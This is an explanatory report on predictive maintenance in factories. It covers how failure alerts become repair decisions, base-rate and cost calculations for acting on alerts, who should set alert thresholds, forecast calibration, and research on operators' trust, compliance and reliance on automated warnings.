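# Accountability for automated maintenance decisions in factories: operator trust, overrides and the human role

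## How a failure prediction becomes a maintenance decision

Predictive maintenance schedules repairs using forecasts of failure made from data on a machine's condition. Factories use it on pumps, motors, gearboxes and other equipment whose breakdown would stop production or injure someone. Sensors record quantities such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and a model compares new readings with old ones. When the comparison suggests a problem, software sends an alert that a failure is likely or that the machine is behaving abnormally. The alert usually comes hours to weeks before any failure.

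When a system predicts a failure, someone still has to decide whether to inspect the machine, repair it, wait or stop the line, though software can take over part of that decision. A plant may ignore a warning and lose a machine, or stop a healthy line for a repair it did not need. Accountability here means the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain such a decision and bear its consequences. It is hard to assign without knowing who decided what, and on what information. The position paper *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) argues that the value of a system depends far less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do about them. This is a judgement, not a measured result, but the route an alert takes through a plant makes it plausible.

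### Repair after breakdown, by calendar and by forecast

The oldest policy is to run a machine until it breaks and then fix it, which engineers call reactive or corrective maintenance. This is sensible for a cheap fan with a spare on the shelf. Preventive maintenance replaces parts at fixed intervals, say every six months, and engineers choose the interval from statistics on many similar parts. But individual parts differ from the average, so some bearings are thrown away with years of life left and others fail a month before they are due for replacement.

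Predictive maintenance aims to schedule repairs according to the condition of each machine. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a February 2026 study of European industry, equates it with condition-based maintenance, which factories have practised for decades. According to the study, AI adds the ability to find more complicated failure patterns in larger and more varied data. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) lists hybrid policies that combine other types of maintenance, and describes costs falling and machine availability rising as a plant moves from repair after breakdown towards prediction.

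Despite that general trend, whether predictive maintenance is worthwhile depends on the machine. The OECD study contrasts a cold rolling mill for flat steel, which runs around the clock and is very expensive to stop, with spinning equipment in a textile factory, where new sensors may cost too much relative to the machines they protect. The evidence that predictive maintenance improves results is also weaker than it looks. In an older survey of American plants by NIST, the US standards institute, heavier use of predictive maintenance was associated with 15% less downtime and an 87% lower defect rate among plants that already did less than half their maintenance after breakdowns. Predictive maintenance may not be the cause, since well-run plants may simply be more likely to have both good maintenance and few defects.

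### From a vibration reading to a prediction

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a centrifugal pump circulates coolant in a factory, and a vibration sensor is fixed to the housing of one of its bearings. The sensor takes many readings a second. Software divides the readings into short segments and reduces each segment to a few numbers, such as the overall strength of the vibration and its strength at particular frequencies. The overall strength has risen gradually for ten days.

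What a model can infer depends on the available data. *Practical Application of Predictive Maintenance* (Tinga, 2025) sets out the possibilities as four questions, from easiest to hardest: is something wrong, what is wrong, how serious is it, and when will the machine fail?

Anomaly detection addresses only whether something is wrong. The model learns the pump's normal behaviour from past readings, scores each new stretch of readings by how far it departs from normal, and flags scores above a threshold. It is the easiest kind to install because it needs no examples of failure. But a flag shows only that the pump is behaving unusually, and a change of speed or a loose sensor could also produce a high score. Pashami and colleagues define an anomaly as any marked departure from the norm, a fault as a departure beyond what the plant permits, and a failure as a fault that permanently disrupts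 the machine's function. An anomaly may never become a fault, and a pump can run with a fault for a long time before it fails.

Diagnosis identifies the fault and, ideally, the faulty part. A worn bearing, a misaligned shaft, an unbalanced rotor and cavitation (vapour bubbles collapsing in the liquid) can all raise vibration, so they have to be distinguished by the pattern of vibration rather than its overall level. When a pit forms in the outer ring of a bearing, for example, each ball that rolls over it strikes the edge, at a rate set by the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. A model usually needs labelled recordings of every fault to learn such patterns, but a well-maintained plant has few. Tinga describes a laboratory rig of motor-driven pumps on which researchers created these faults deliberately, so that every recording has the correct label. However, the laboratory is quieter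 than a factory floor, with no other machines running nearby.

To judge how severe a fault is, an engineer can compare a crack's length directly with a safe limit, but vibration measures damage only indirectly, so someone has to work out how much vibration corresponds to how much damage. Tinga notes that where nobody has done this, plants set the threshold by experience, which means trial and error.

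A forecast of remaining useful life estimates how much longer a part will run before it fails. It should be a range, such as "two to six weeks", because a single figure such as "23 days" implies too much precision. Plants want this output most because planners can compare it with the production schedule. It is also the hardest to produce, because the model has to learn from histories that end in failure, which maintenance is meant to prevent. Tinga estimates that researchers developed and tested about 95% of published methods on artificial benchmark data. Handbook failure rates are not a substitute for real failure histories, since they describe whole populations of parts rather than a particular bearing under a particular load. A factory that buys a display of remaining life would benefit from asking which real failures the forecast is based on.

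### From alert to recorded finding

When the pump's score crosses the threshold, the software sends an alert. An alert differs from an alarm, which signals to the control room that a machine or process is outside its limits now and needs a timely response. The coolant is still flowing and nothing forces anyone to act, so somebody has to decide whether to.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a case in the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 staff, where failure warnings went to the plant operator. The operator already started and stopped the plant, prepared production runs, saw to the supply of parts and did basic repairs. For each warning, the operator also had to inspect the plant on site, judge whether the problem was real, negotiate a repair slot and write a record. Many early warnings had no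 real cause, and operators coped by pooling warnings and deciding which were urgent. The study rests on company documents and four interviews, so it cannot show how common this is. Pooling matters for accountability because an operator who sets a warning aside has in effect decided to keep the machine running, and may leave no record of that decision.

Suppose the operator walks over to the pump, hears a faint grinding and asks a technician to take a second reading. The plant can then start a repair, prepare for one without committing to it, or reject the alert. If the plant decides to repair the pump, the maintenance planner issues a work order, which is the formal instruction to inspect or repair a machine, recorded in the maintenance software. The repair needs a part, a qualified person and a time when the pump can be stopped. Pashami and colleagues describe a harder case, a wind turbine,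 where the repair team also has to arrange transport and wait for suitable weather.

The technician replaces the bearing on Thursday and records the finding. Plants often do this last step badly. According to Tinga, many companies log their faults but often don't describe the type of failure precisely and consistently, because the task tends to fall to the machine's operator, who may not know enough to identify it. The model can't learn from an entry that reads "pump repaired", and nobody can use it six months later to establish whether the alert was right.

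Engineers call an alert a hit if the machine would have failed in the forecast period and a false alarm if it would not have. A miss is a failure that no alert preceded. Once a technician replaces a bearing in response to an alert, that bearing can no longer fail, so the best evidence of whether the repair was necessary is lost. Inspecting the old bearing helps somewhat, since a cracked ring supports the alert and a clean one counts against it, but a bearing with a small pit might still have lasted another year.

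Tinga recommends expert inspection of replaced parts for this reason. Another remedy is to let some parts run until they fail. The Dutch defence ministry is doing this with fuel injectors on a fleet of diesel engines. Each engine has several injectors and keeps running if one fails, and spares are close at hand. Few factories could risk this with a critical pump. Missed failures are much easier to count than false alarms because the machine stops, so a plant's records will tend to be more reliable on misses. How many alerts turn out false also depends on how rare failures are, as the next section explains.

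### The people involved and what each controls

Job titles vary, and in a small factory one person may hold several of these roles.

| Role | Controls | Usually judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | Running the machine; often the first look at an alert | Planned output without stoppages |
| Technician | Inspection, repair and the recorded finding | Jobs finished, few repeat repairs |
| Maintenance planner | Timing of work orders, parts and staff | A schedule that holds |
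| Reliability engineer | Alert thresholds, choice of machines to monitor, study of past failures | Fewer failures over months and years |
| Production manager | Whether and when the line stops | Output and deliveries this week |
| Outside supplier | The model or monitoring service, sometimes the data | Contract terms, renewal, customer confidence |

The reliability engineer wants a two-hour stop on Thursday for the coolant pump, but the production manager has an order to ship on Friday. The cost of the stop is certain and appears in this week's figures. The benefit is preventing a breakdown at some unknown later date, and no report will list it. Both people are being reasonable, but they answer for results over different periods. If the plant judges the manager only on weekly output, it has more or less decided against the stop before the alert arrives.

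Thresholds can also cause conflict, because whoever sets them determines the amount of work. Middle managers at the car plant worried that employees might adjust the software to spare themselves maintenance tasks, though Herrmann gives no instance of this happening. The managers considered allowing only a few "key users" to change warnings or assign the resulting work. But a key user who never has to go to the machine could just as conceivably set a threshold that sends others there too often, because the key user would do none of the extra work.

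The decision is more complicated when an outside supplier does the monitoring. Herrmann's other case is a pump manufacturer whose service team of electricians, mechatronic engineers and data analysts monitors pumps at customers' sites. Its monitoring tool uses fixed rules to catch known malfunctions and anomaly detection to look for unfamiliar ones. Customers may run the tool themselves, but many prefer to leave it to the manufacturer. The supplier then understands the data but generally has to leave stopping the line to the customer, who may be unable to check the analysis. Their interests can also differ. A supplier that also sells parts gains from early replacement, and any supplier has reason to worry more about missing a failure than about making a few unnecessary visits.

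The OECD study found that in 2024, about 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI software and 3% used AI that external providers had developed for them, while fewer than 2% had built their own.

### Prediction, recommendation and automatic action

Software can turn the same vibration reading into a prediction, a recommendation or an automatic action. A prediction might be that a bearing will probably fail within two to six weeks, which leaves people to decide whether to believe it and what to do. A recommendation might be to replace the bearing on Thursday at two o'clock. It relies on assumptions that somebody has built into the software about what a stoppage costs and how much risk is tolerable, and the person at the screen accepts, changes or refuses it. With an automatic action, the software orders the part, creates the work order or slows the pump, and people have to notice and step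 in if necessary. An override is an authorized person's decision to reject, delay or change what the system recommends or has started.

Herrmann describes two workflows that show how much this matters. One rests on some interviewees' assumption that nearly every warning would be genuine. The system can then propose the remedy, find a repair slot, assign staff and order parts, with a human supervisor approving each step. Herrmann expects this work to become monotonous and the routine to lead supervisors to trust the system too much. The plant operators objected that a supervisor in charge of a whole series of robot stations would lack the experience gained from looking after them daily.

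The pump maker's analysts assumed the opposite, that many flagged outliers are harmless. In their workflow, a suspicion can come from the sensors or from an operator's own observation, and people check both the data and the machine before anyone commits to a repair. This takes more labour. Herrmann presents the two workflows as options drawn from interviews and does not test them against each other, so the comparison cannot show which leads to fewer breakdowns. It does reveal a problem for accountability, because the approval chain puts a name against every step even though the person named may have examined almost nothing.

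Pashami and colleagues judged in 2023 that plants could rarely automate the entire chain, because too much of the relevant context is not in a form software can reason with. That view may now be more outdated for scheduling staff and ordering parts than for diagnosing why a pump sounds wrong.

### How many factories use predictive maintenance

The best European figures do not separate predictive maintenance from other uses of AI in production. They come from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which the OECD study analyses. In 2024, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used any AI. About a quarter of those, or 2.8% of all manufacturers, used it in production processes, which also include quality control and autonomous robots. The share using AI in production processes was higher in petroleum refining (10.7%) and pharmaceuticals (7.6%). Across all manufacturers,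 the share using AI for predictive maintenance alone was probably below 2.8%.

These numbers are probably already too low. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports later Eurostat figures, in which the share of enterprises using AI across the economy rose from 13.5% in 2024 to just under 20% in 2025. If AI use in manufacturing grew at the same rate, roughly 4% of manufacturers would have been using it in production by 2025, though this extrapolation should carry little weight.

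The figures also leave out plants that monitor vibration trends without AI. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises* covered this more directly in 2021 by asking about connected devices for condition-based maintenance. Use was highest in energy and water supply, at 41% of the firms that had connected devices, so the share in manufacturing was lower.

The American figure looks higher, but it counts plants rather than firms and covers AI for any purpose. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and found that 22.8% reported some use of AI as of 2021. The share was far lower when weighted by how intensively plants used AI. Soileau and Harris (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing Adoption Study 2025*, report that most American manufacturers are still at an early stage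 with AI, but their survey had only 117 respondents, recruited largely through industry associations.

The trade press reports much higher adoption figures. Reliamag's *Predictive Maintenance Adoption Rates* compares several surveys, and much of the variation in their results comes from how the question was worded. In a 2018 magazine survey, about 51% of respondents said yes to a broad question about whether they used predictive maintenance. In a 2017 survey of 280 European firms, 11% placed themselves at the level where firms apply machine learning to large datasets, and two-thirds placed themselves in the bottom two levels.

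## What an alert tells the person who reads it

Whoever reads an alert on the coolant pump needs to know how likely the pump is to fail. A supplier's figure such as "catches 90% of failures" gives the share of failing pumps that trigger an alert, not the share of pumps with alerts that will fail. When failures are rare, the second number can be far lower than the first.

### From an alert to a probability

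Suppose a factory monitors 100 similar pumps for ten weeks, or 1,000 machine-weeks, and ten of those machine-weeks would end in a failure if nobody intervened. The base rate, the share of machines that fail in a given period, is then 1% a week. The model detects 90% of the failures and raises false alarms in 5% of the other machine-weeks.

| | Pump would fail | Pump would not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
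| Alert | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| No alert | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Nine of roughly 58 alerts are true, so a pump with an alert has about a 15% chance of failing that week, compared with about 0.1% for a pump without one. An alert is therefore still probably false, even though it indicates a risk fifteen times the base rate.

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alert is true. The hit rate times the base rate is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the false alarm rate times the share of weeks without a failure is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. The chance of failure after an alert is the first product divided by the sum of both, 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%. With the same model, less than 2% of alerts would be true on newer pumps that fail once in 1,000 machine-weeks, and nearly half would be true on old pumps that fail at a rate of 5% a week. So a supplier's results from one plant may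 be a poor guide to another, even if the model has the same hit and false alarm rates in both.

Du, Huang and Yang (*Not all information is equal*, 2019) give a similar example from airport security. If 1% of bags contain a threat, a detector that is right about 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags is right only 16% of the times it sounds. They then tested which figures help people most. Sixty participants steered simulated drones while a detector helped them look for threats in photographs. One group learned the detector's predictive values, which are the chance of a threat after an alert and the chance of no threat after silence. Another group learned the share of threats it detected (its hit rate) and the share of harmless scenes in which it stayed silent.

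When the better of two detectors was silent, people who knew its predictive values accepted this without checking 91% of the time, against 60% for those who knew its hit rates. With the worse detector, the figures were 84% and 38%. Silence was correct 97% of the time with the better detector and 92% with the worse one, so much of the extra checking was wasted, and the group with hit rates scored lower overall. The groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to alerts. Participants were not told the base rate, which suppliers also often leave out. Without it, people cannot work out from hit rates how likely silence is to be correct, so the result may owe as much to missing information as to poor reasoning.

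### When a repair is worth its cost

Say that repairing the pump costs 2,000 euros and a failure costs 50,000 euros in damage and lost production. If the plant leaves the pump alone, its expected cost is the chance of failure times 50,000. Repair is cheaper when

chance of failure × 50,000 > 2,000,

which means when the chance of failure is above 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. At 15%, leaving the pump alone costs about 7,700 euros on average, so the plant should repair it. Over all the alerts in the example, repairing every time costs about 117,000 euros and ignoring every alert costs 450,000.

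A technician who follows this policy will open five or six healthy pumps for every faulty one. Neither a needless repair nor a failure without an alert is in itself evidence of a bad decision, so anyone who reviews the decision later has to judge it by the chance of a fault and the costs as they appeared at the time. A manager who goes by the number of needless repairs may wrongly blame the model or the technician.

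The rule also favours leaving the newer pumps alone after an alert. The model and the costs are the same, but an alert on these pumps means less than a 2% chance of failure.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity alerts, states the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This gives the same 4% if the cost of a miss is 48,000 euros, the difference in cost between a failure and a timely repair.

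Both versions assume that the repair works and introduces no new fault. They also assume that the only options are repairing now and doing nothing, which is rarely true in a factory.

### Inspecting, waiting and sharing out the crew

Suppose a technician can inspect the bearing for 200 euros and always tells a failing one from a healthy one. Inspecting first costs 200 euros plus a 15% chance of a 2,000-euro repair, or about 500 euros on average. That is far better than either repairing at once or ignoring the alert. Inspection would be worthwhile at any chance of failure between about 0.4% and 90%. In practice, though, technicians miss some failing bearings. With these costs, if they miss more than about one in five, inspecting first is worse than repairing straight away, because the plant will leave some failing pumps running.

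Inspecting a machine without an alert would waste money, since an inspection costs 200 euros and, at a 0.1% chance of failure, saves about 50 on average. People may do it anyway. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, reported in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, people facing high risk with a system prone to false alarms checked more often, both when there was an alarm and when there wasn't. A plant that counts only the inspections triggered by alerts could therefore underestimate its inspection work.

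Waiting can be sensible too. Suppose that nobody can inspect the bearing without stopping the line, and that the line will stop anyway on Saturday, when the repair would cost only 800 euros. Waiting saves 1,200 euros but risks a failure that costs 49,200 euros more than the Saturday repair, so it is worthwhile if the chance of failure before Saturday is below 2.4%. If the 15% risk is spread equally over the week, each day carries about 2.1%. The repair can therefore wait if the alert comes on Friday, but not if it comes on Thursday. An alert that gives only "15% this week" is hard to use without some idea of when in the week the failure would come.

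Tan and Basten (2026), in *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, derive a rule for a machine whose risk keeps rising, by comparing action now with action at the next opportunity. Let *a* be the cost of preventive action, *A* the loss from a failure and *b* the benefit of running for one more period. The owner should act once the chance of failure in the period exceeds

*b* ÷ (*A* + *b* − *a*).

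If another week from the old bearing is worth 300 euros, the threshold for the pump is about 0.6%. This is much lower than 4% because the bearing will need replacing soon anyway, so waiting gains only a week of use. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) applies the same comparison to spare parts, comparing the expected cost of ordering a part now with that of ordering it at the next decision time. If a part takes a long time to deliver, the plant may decide to order it well before deciding to make the repair.

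This assumes that someone is free to do the work. If the crew can take only one job, it should take the one with the larger expected saving, even if the other alert is more likely to be true. Repairing a conveyor motor with a 40% chance of a 10,000-euro failure saves 2,000 euros on average if the repair costs 2,000. Repairing the pump, which has a 15% chance of failure, saves 5,700 on average. If the jobs take different amounts of time, the planner can compare savings per hour of work.

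Injury is harder to include in this calculation. A plant could add a sum for it to the 50,000 euros, but the plant would save the cost of the repair while a worker, who probably had no say in the sum, would bear the injury. According to the trade publisher Reliabilityweb, companies demand a business case for maintenance tasks except where someone could die. A reasonable approach is to set a maximum chance of dangerous failure in advance and stop the machine if the risk exceeds it, whatever the repair costs. It is often cheaper than stopping the pump to keep people away from it until someone has inspected it.

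### Where to set the alert threshold, and who should set it

Lowering the alert threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Catching more failures with fewer false alarms requires a better model or better data.

The table shows three invented settings for one model over the same 1,000 machine-weeks. The middle row is the example above. Each inspection costs 200 euros and always gives the correct result.

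| Threshold | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, repairing after every alert | Total cost, inspecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 10 | 4 | €232,000 | €215,000 |
| Middle | 9 | 50 | 1 | €167,000 | €80,000 |
| Low | 9.8 | 198 | 0.2 | €426,000 | €71,000 |

The low threshold is the worst of the three if every alert leads to a repair, but the best if every alert leads to an inspection. The extra alerts it produces have only about a 0.5% chance of being true, which is too low to justify a repair but just enough to justify an inspection. It also means more than 200 inspections instead of about 60, which the crew may not be able to do. So nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing how people will respond to an alert. Repeated false alarms also change how they respond, which the next section covers.

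*Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) simulates lighting maintenance and shows the same trade-off in more detail. Replacing lamps at a 0.1% risk of failure cost about 513 units in total, of which 486 went on premature replacements. The total was lowest, at about 478, with a 13% threshold. It rose to roughly 497 at about 35%, with fewer premature replacements but more downtime. Even at the best threshold, more than half the cost went on replacements that the simulation classed as premature. The total varied fairly little between thresholds, so in a case like this a plant loses little by setting the threshold somewhat wrong. At very high thresholds, many lamps qualified for replacement at the same visit, which would be awkward for a small crew.

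One threshold for the whole plant is unlikely to suit every machine. In a retrospective study of bridge monitoring, *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the cheapest threshold varied between sensors, partly with their distance from the damage. Costs also affect which model to buy. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) found that one fault detector was cheaper than a close rival only where a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed stretch of faulty readings. But this comparison ignores when the first alarm comes, although a warning two weeks before a failure is worth much more than one an hour before.

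The experimental evidence on letting each user adjust the threshold is discouraging, even though users know their machines. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues ran two simulations of factory quality control with 72 and 57 industrial engineering students. A red or green signal marked each product as faulty or intact, and the students chose the threshold for red. They knew the share of faulty products and the penalty for each kind of error. Some also saw predictive values for each setting they considered, some saw hit rates and similar figures, and some saw neither.

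In the first experiment, students given predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those given hit rates and 11.8 for those given neither, though only the difference between the best and worst groups was statistically significant. Every group responded too little to costs. When false alarms became more expensive than misses, the best threshold moved by 1.7 units on the experiment's scale, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. Many said they aimed for about 95% certainty about one kind of event and 85% about the other. Someone with that habit would think a model with 15% true alerts was broken and raise the threshold, even where misses are expensive enough to justify that many false alarms.

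The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and experienced staff might do better. But the students learned after every product whether they had been right, which maintenance staff seldom do.

The reliability engineer is probably the best person to calculate the alert threshold, using stoppage costs from production and a realistic limit on inspections from maintenance. Safety staff should be able to set a maximum risk that the others cannot override. The supplier can report how the model performs at each setting, but it shouldn't choose the threshold alone because it doesn't bear the cost of a stopped line. A named manager should approve the threshold and record the assumed costs, so that if a pump fails without an alert, someone can explain why the threshold was set where it was.

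### When people know the odds

More accurate failure probabilities may not be enough to improve decisions. Tan and Basten tested this with 180 students at a Chinese university, who each managed a fictitious machine for 20 rounds. At every stage, they saw the machine's exact chance of failure and chose either to pay 1 yuan to prevent a failure or to keep it running and earn another yuan. A failure ended the round and cost 4, 6 or 10 yuan, depending on the group.

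| Loss from a failure | Best threshold for acting | Average threshold people used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% |

People acted too late when the loss was large and too early when it was small. With the largest loss, 40% of rounds ended in failure, compared with 18% under the best policy. The speed of deterioration should not have affected the threshold, but people let the risk rise for longer when the machine could deteriorate faster.

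The number of decisions participants had already made also affected their choices. In a further experiment, the chance of failure stayed at 10%, so paying was never worthwhile, yet participants paid in 24% of rounds when the loss was 4 and 33% when it was 6. Tan and Basten attribute the pattern mainly to anticipated regret, and suggest that plants could improve decisions by changing how often they ask people to make them. This is plausible, but they did not test it in a plant.

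The researchers repeated the game with 39 researchers and practitioners in condition-based maintenance and found a similar pattern. Each group had only seven or eight people and no money was at stake, so the lack of a significant response to the size of the loss is weak evidence on its own. But the same groups did respond significantly to the speed of deterioration, so the game was large enough to detect some effects.

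Botzer's students and Tan and Basten's participants made much the same mistake, paying more attention to how likely a failure was than to what it would cost. If this carries over to factories, the machines most at risk of late repair are those whose failure is unlikely but very expensive. Showing the expected loss in euros next to the probability might help, though neither experiment tested this.

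### What a confidence score means

Many systems show a score with each alert, such as "95% failure risk". The score is calibrated if about 95% of machines with that score go on to fail. A model can be good at ranking pumps by risk of failure and still give percentages that are badly wrong.

Training methods can make a model's score overstate the chance of failure. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) trains its basic model with a common method that penalises errors on rare failures more heavily, to keep the model from always predicting no failure. If 1% of cases are failures and the method gives them as much total weight as non-failures, a pump with a true 15% chance of failing will get a score of about 95%.

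Such a score can still be useful. The benchmark's cost-aware models try different thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest total cost, counting a miss as 50 times as expensive as a false alarm. That works even if the scores are not real probabilities. But a manager who reads 95% as near certainty may stop the line for a pump that only needed an inspection. Understating the risk is more dangerous. If the software shows 2% for a pump whose true chance of failure is 8%, the score falls below the 4% threshold and the pump keeps running.

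An engineer can check calibration by grouping similar past scores and comparing each group with how often faults occurred. Repairs hide which alerts were right, so the check depends on good inspection records. The engineer should repeat it whenever the model is used on machines with a different base rate of faults.

### Reading a forecast of remaining life

Suppose the software forecasts that the bearing has two to six weeks left. The forecast is incomplete without the probability attached to that range. If it is an 80% range, with the remaining 20% split equally between the two ends, there is a 10% chance that the bearing will fail within two weeks. Given the pump's costs and a choice between repairing and doing nothing, that is well above the 4% threshold. The plant should therefore act before two weeks have passed, and assuming that it has about four could be a costly mistake.

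The useful figure is the chance of failure before the next good opportunity to repair. A forecast of failure in three and a half to four and a half weeks has the same midpoint as one of two to six weeks, but it would make waiting for a planned stop in week three much safer. Huynh, Grall and Berenguer (2018) developed a maintenance policy that uses the precision of the forecast to decide when to intervene. In simulations of 2,000 components, *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) found that more precise forecasts lowered maintenance costs under all three policies it compared, and that a simple policy with a well-chosen threshold did best.

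*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) proposes rules that a planner could apply to each forecast. An engine with under 20 cycles of predicted life and low uncertainty goes to maintenance at once, and one with 20 to 50 cycles waits for the next planned downtime. If the uncertainty exceeds 15% of the predicted life, someone inspects the engine, even if the average forecast looks safe. An alternative rule is to act when there is a 5% chance of fewer than ten cycles remaining, which makes the accepted risk explicit. These numbers are for aircraft engines, so a factory would need its own.

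Ranges can also be miscalibrated. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) warns that overconfident forecasts can lead to unexpected failures or to replacing parts that still have useful life. A range from one model may also hide disagreement between models. *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025) examined 19 models trained on a standard engine dataset and found that relying on just one was riskier for some groups of engines than others. A planner has good reason to order an inspection when a second reasonable model gives a very different date.

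### What silence leaves out

The 0.1% chance of failure when there is no alert covers only the kinds of failure in the example. A vibration sensor on a bearing may give no warning of a fault in the pump's power supply. If such faults cause another five failures in every 1,000 machine-weeks, a pump with no alert has about a 0.6% chance of failing in a given week. These extra failures would not change the model's reported hit rate if the supplier counted only bearing failures.

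In *The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month*, Podgortsev (2026) describes a stoppage caused by a failure mode that nobody had thought to monitor. The price of a part is a poor guide to how much its failure will cost.

Adding sensors can't provide warning of every failure. Reliabilityweb notes that condition monitoring works only for components with a useful interval between the first detectable sign of a defect and the failure. A bearing that grinds for weeks has such an interval, but for an electronic part that works until the moment it fails, a spare on the shelf may be more useful than a sensor. A disconnected sensor can also look the same as a healthy machine unless the software reports missing data separately.

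A plant can deal with some of this by listing, for each machine, which failures its sensors can detect and which they can't. An operator who smells burning near a pump with no alert should know that the vibration model was not designed to detect electrical faults.

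## Trust and appropriate use of predictions

Technicians may ignore an alert even when they know the probability behind it, or act on one they barely understand. Researchers often attribute such differences to trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They argue that beliefs about a system shape trust in it, which shapes the intention to use it, and that people act on that intention if circumstances allow.

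Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a prediction. A technician may trust an alert on the coolant pump but leave the pump running because there is no spare bearing in stock. A colleague who distrusts the alert may repair the pump because a supervisor insists. Someone reading the maintenance record would then misjudge how much each of them trusted the alert. Anyone explaining a missed repair should find out what prevented it before blaming a lack of trust.

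Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much tend to rely on it where it fails, which Lee and See call misuse. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a system too little reject help they could have used, which is called disuse. For example, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

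Trust also needs to vary with the task. A technician who trusts the monitoring software moderately for every task will probably trust it too little on worn bearings and too much on electrical faults, which a vibration sensor can't detect.

Staff's trust in an AI system may have little to do with how well it performs. In *An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed staff just after their company had launched an AI system for diagnosing equipment faults. Trust in the system was higher among staff who saw top management as committed to AI, who worked under authoritarian leaders or who trusted the people promoting it. The staff would have had little time to see whether its diagnoses were right. High reported trust in a new system may therefore mainly reflect managers' enthusiasm for it, though the survey covered only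 one company and measured attitudes, not what staff did with the diagnoses.

### Acting on alerts and depending on silence

Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineering researcher at Tel Aviv University, distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that are often lumped together as "trust". Compliance is acting when an alert appears, while reliance is not acting because no alert has appeared. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms for practical work because they describe what people visibly do without assuming why. A plant can measure compliance by counting the alerts that led to an inspection or repair. Reliance is harder to observe because it consists of work that nobody did, but it should show up as fewer checks on machines without alerts.

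Staff comply with a system when they act on its alerts, and rely on it when they leave machines without alerts unchecked. False alarms ought to reduce compliance, because someone who opens a pump after an alert and finds nothing wrong learns that alerts are often false and will probably act on fewer of them. Misses ought to reduce reliance, since staff who have seen a pump fail without an alert will go back to checking pumps that have none. A lower alert threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it should reduce compliance and increase reliance. A questionnaire that asks only how much staff trust the system might show no change.

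The drone experiment by Du and colleagues gives some idea of how strongly people react to misses. Among participants who knew only the detectors' hit rates, reliance fell 22 points when the detectors' silence was correct five points less often.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured both kinds of behaviour in a simulated factory quality check. Eighty students used the length of bars on a screen to judge whether products were faulty. Half of the products were faulty, and the researchers made the task hard enough that a person working alone should be right about 80% of the time. The students then made 200 more decisions with the help of a red or green signal, which was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. By the researchers' standard, people should follow the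 more accurate signal and ignore the less accurate one.

Each student had a cut-off, the point at which the evidence was strong enough to reject a product. The researchers compared it with and without the signals:

compliance = cut-off alone − cut-off after a red signal

reliance = cut-off after a green signal − cut-off alone

Someone who ignores the signals scores zero on both. The students used the better system too little and the worse one too much. Their confidence in their own judgement was about equal to their trust in the better system, although the system was more accurate than they were. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better system and improved their results, but they still overused the worse one.

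A common theory holds that people follow a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. *Understanding Is Key* describes simulations of a pasteurisation plant that support this theory, though operators there also turned to unreliable automation during faults they couldn't manage by hand. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students who trusted the system more also relied on it more, but their self-confidence made no difference, which doesn't fit the theory well. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students treated the system as a teammate and divided the work badly because nobody had assigned responsibility for the decision. They did not test this, but the same could easily happen in a plant where the operator assumes the software is monitoring the pump and the reliability engineer assumes the operator is.

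False alarms can damage reliance as well as compliance. Wiczorek and Meyer's earlier experiment suggests this, since participants did extra checking when there was no alarm. The loss of reliance may not be logical, because a system that raises too many alarms may miss very little, but someone who thinks a detector is broken is unlikely to trust it much when it raises no alarm.

Evidence from driving is mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that false alarms reduced compliance and might slow drivers' responses to real emergencies, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In the paper's own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. One earlier study found a benefit, because drivers who ignored the system suffered less when it missed a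 hazard. False alarms therefore tend to reduce compliance, but a plant would need to check its own records before assuming how large the effect is.

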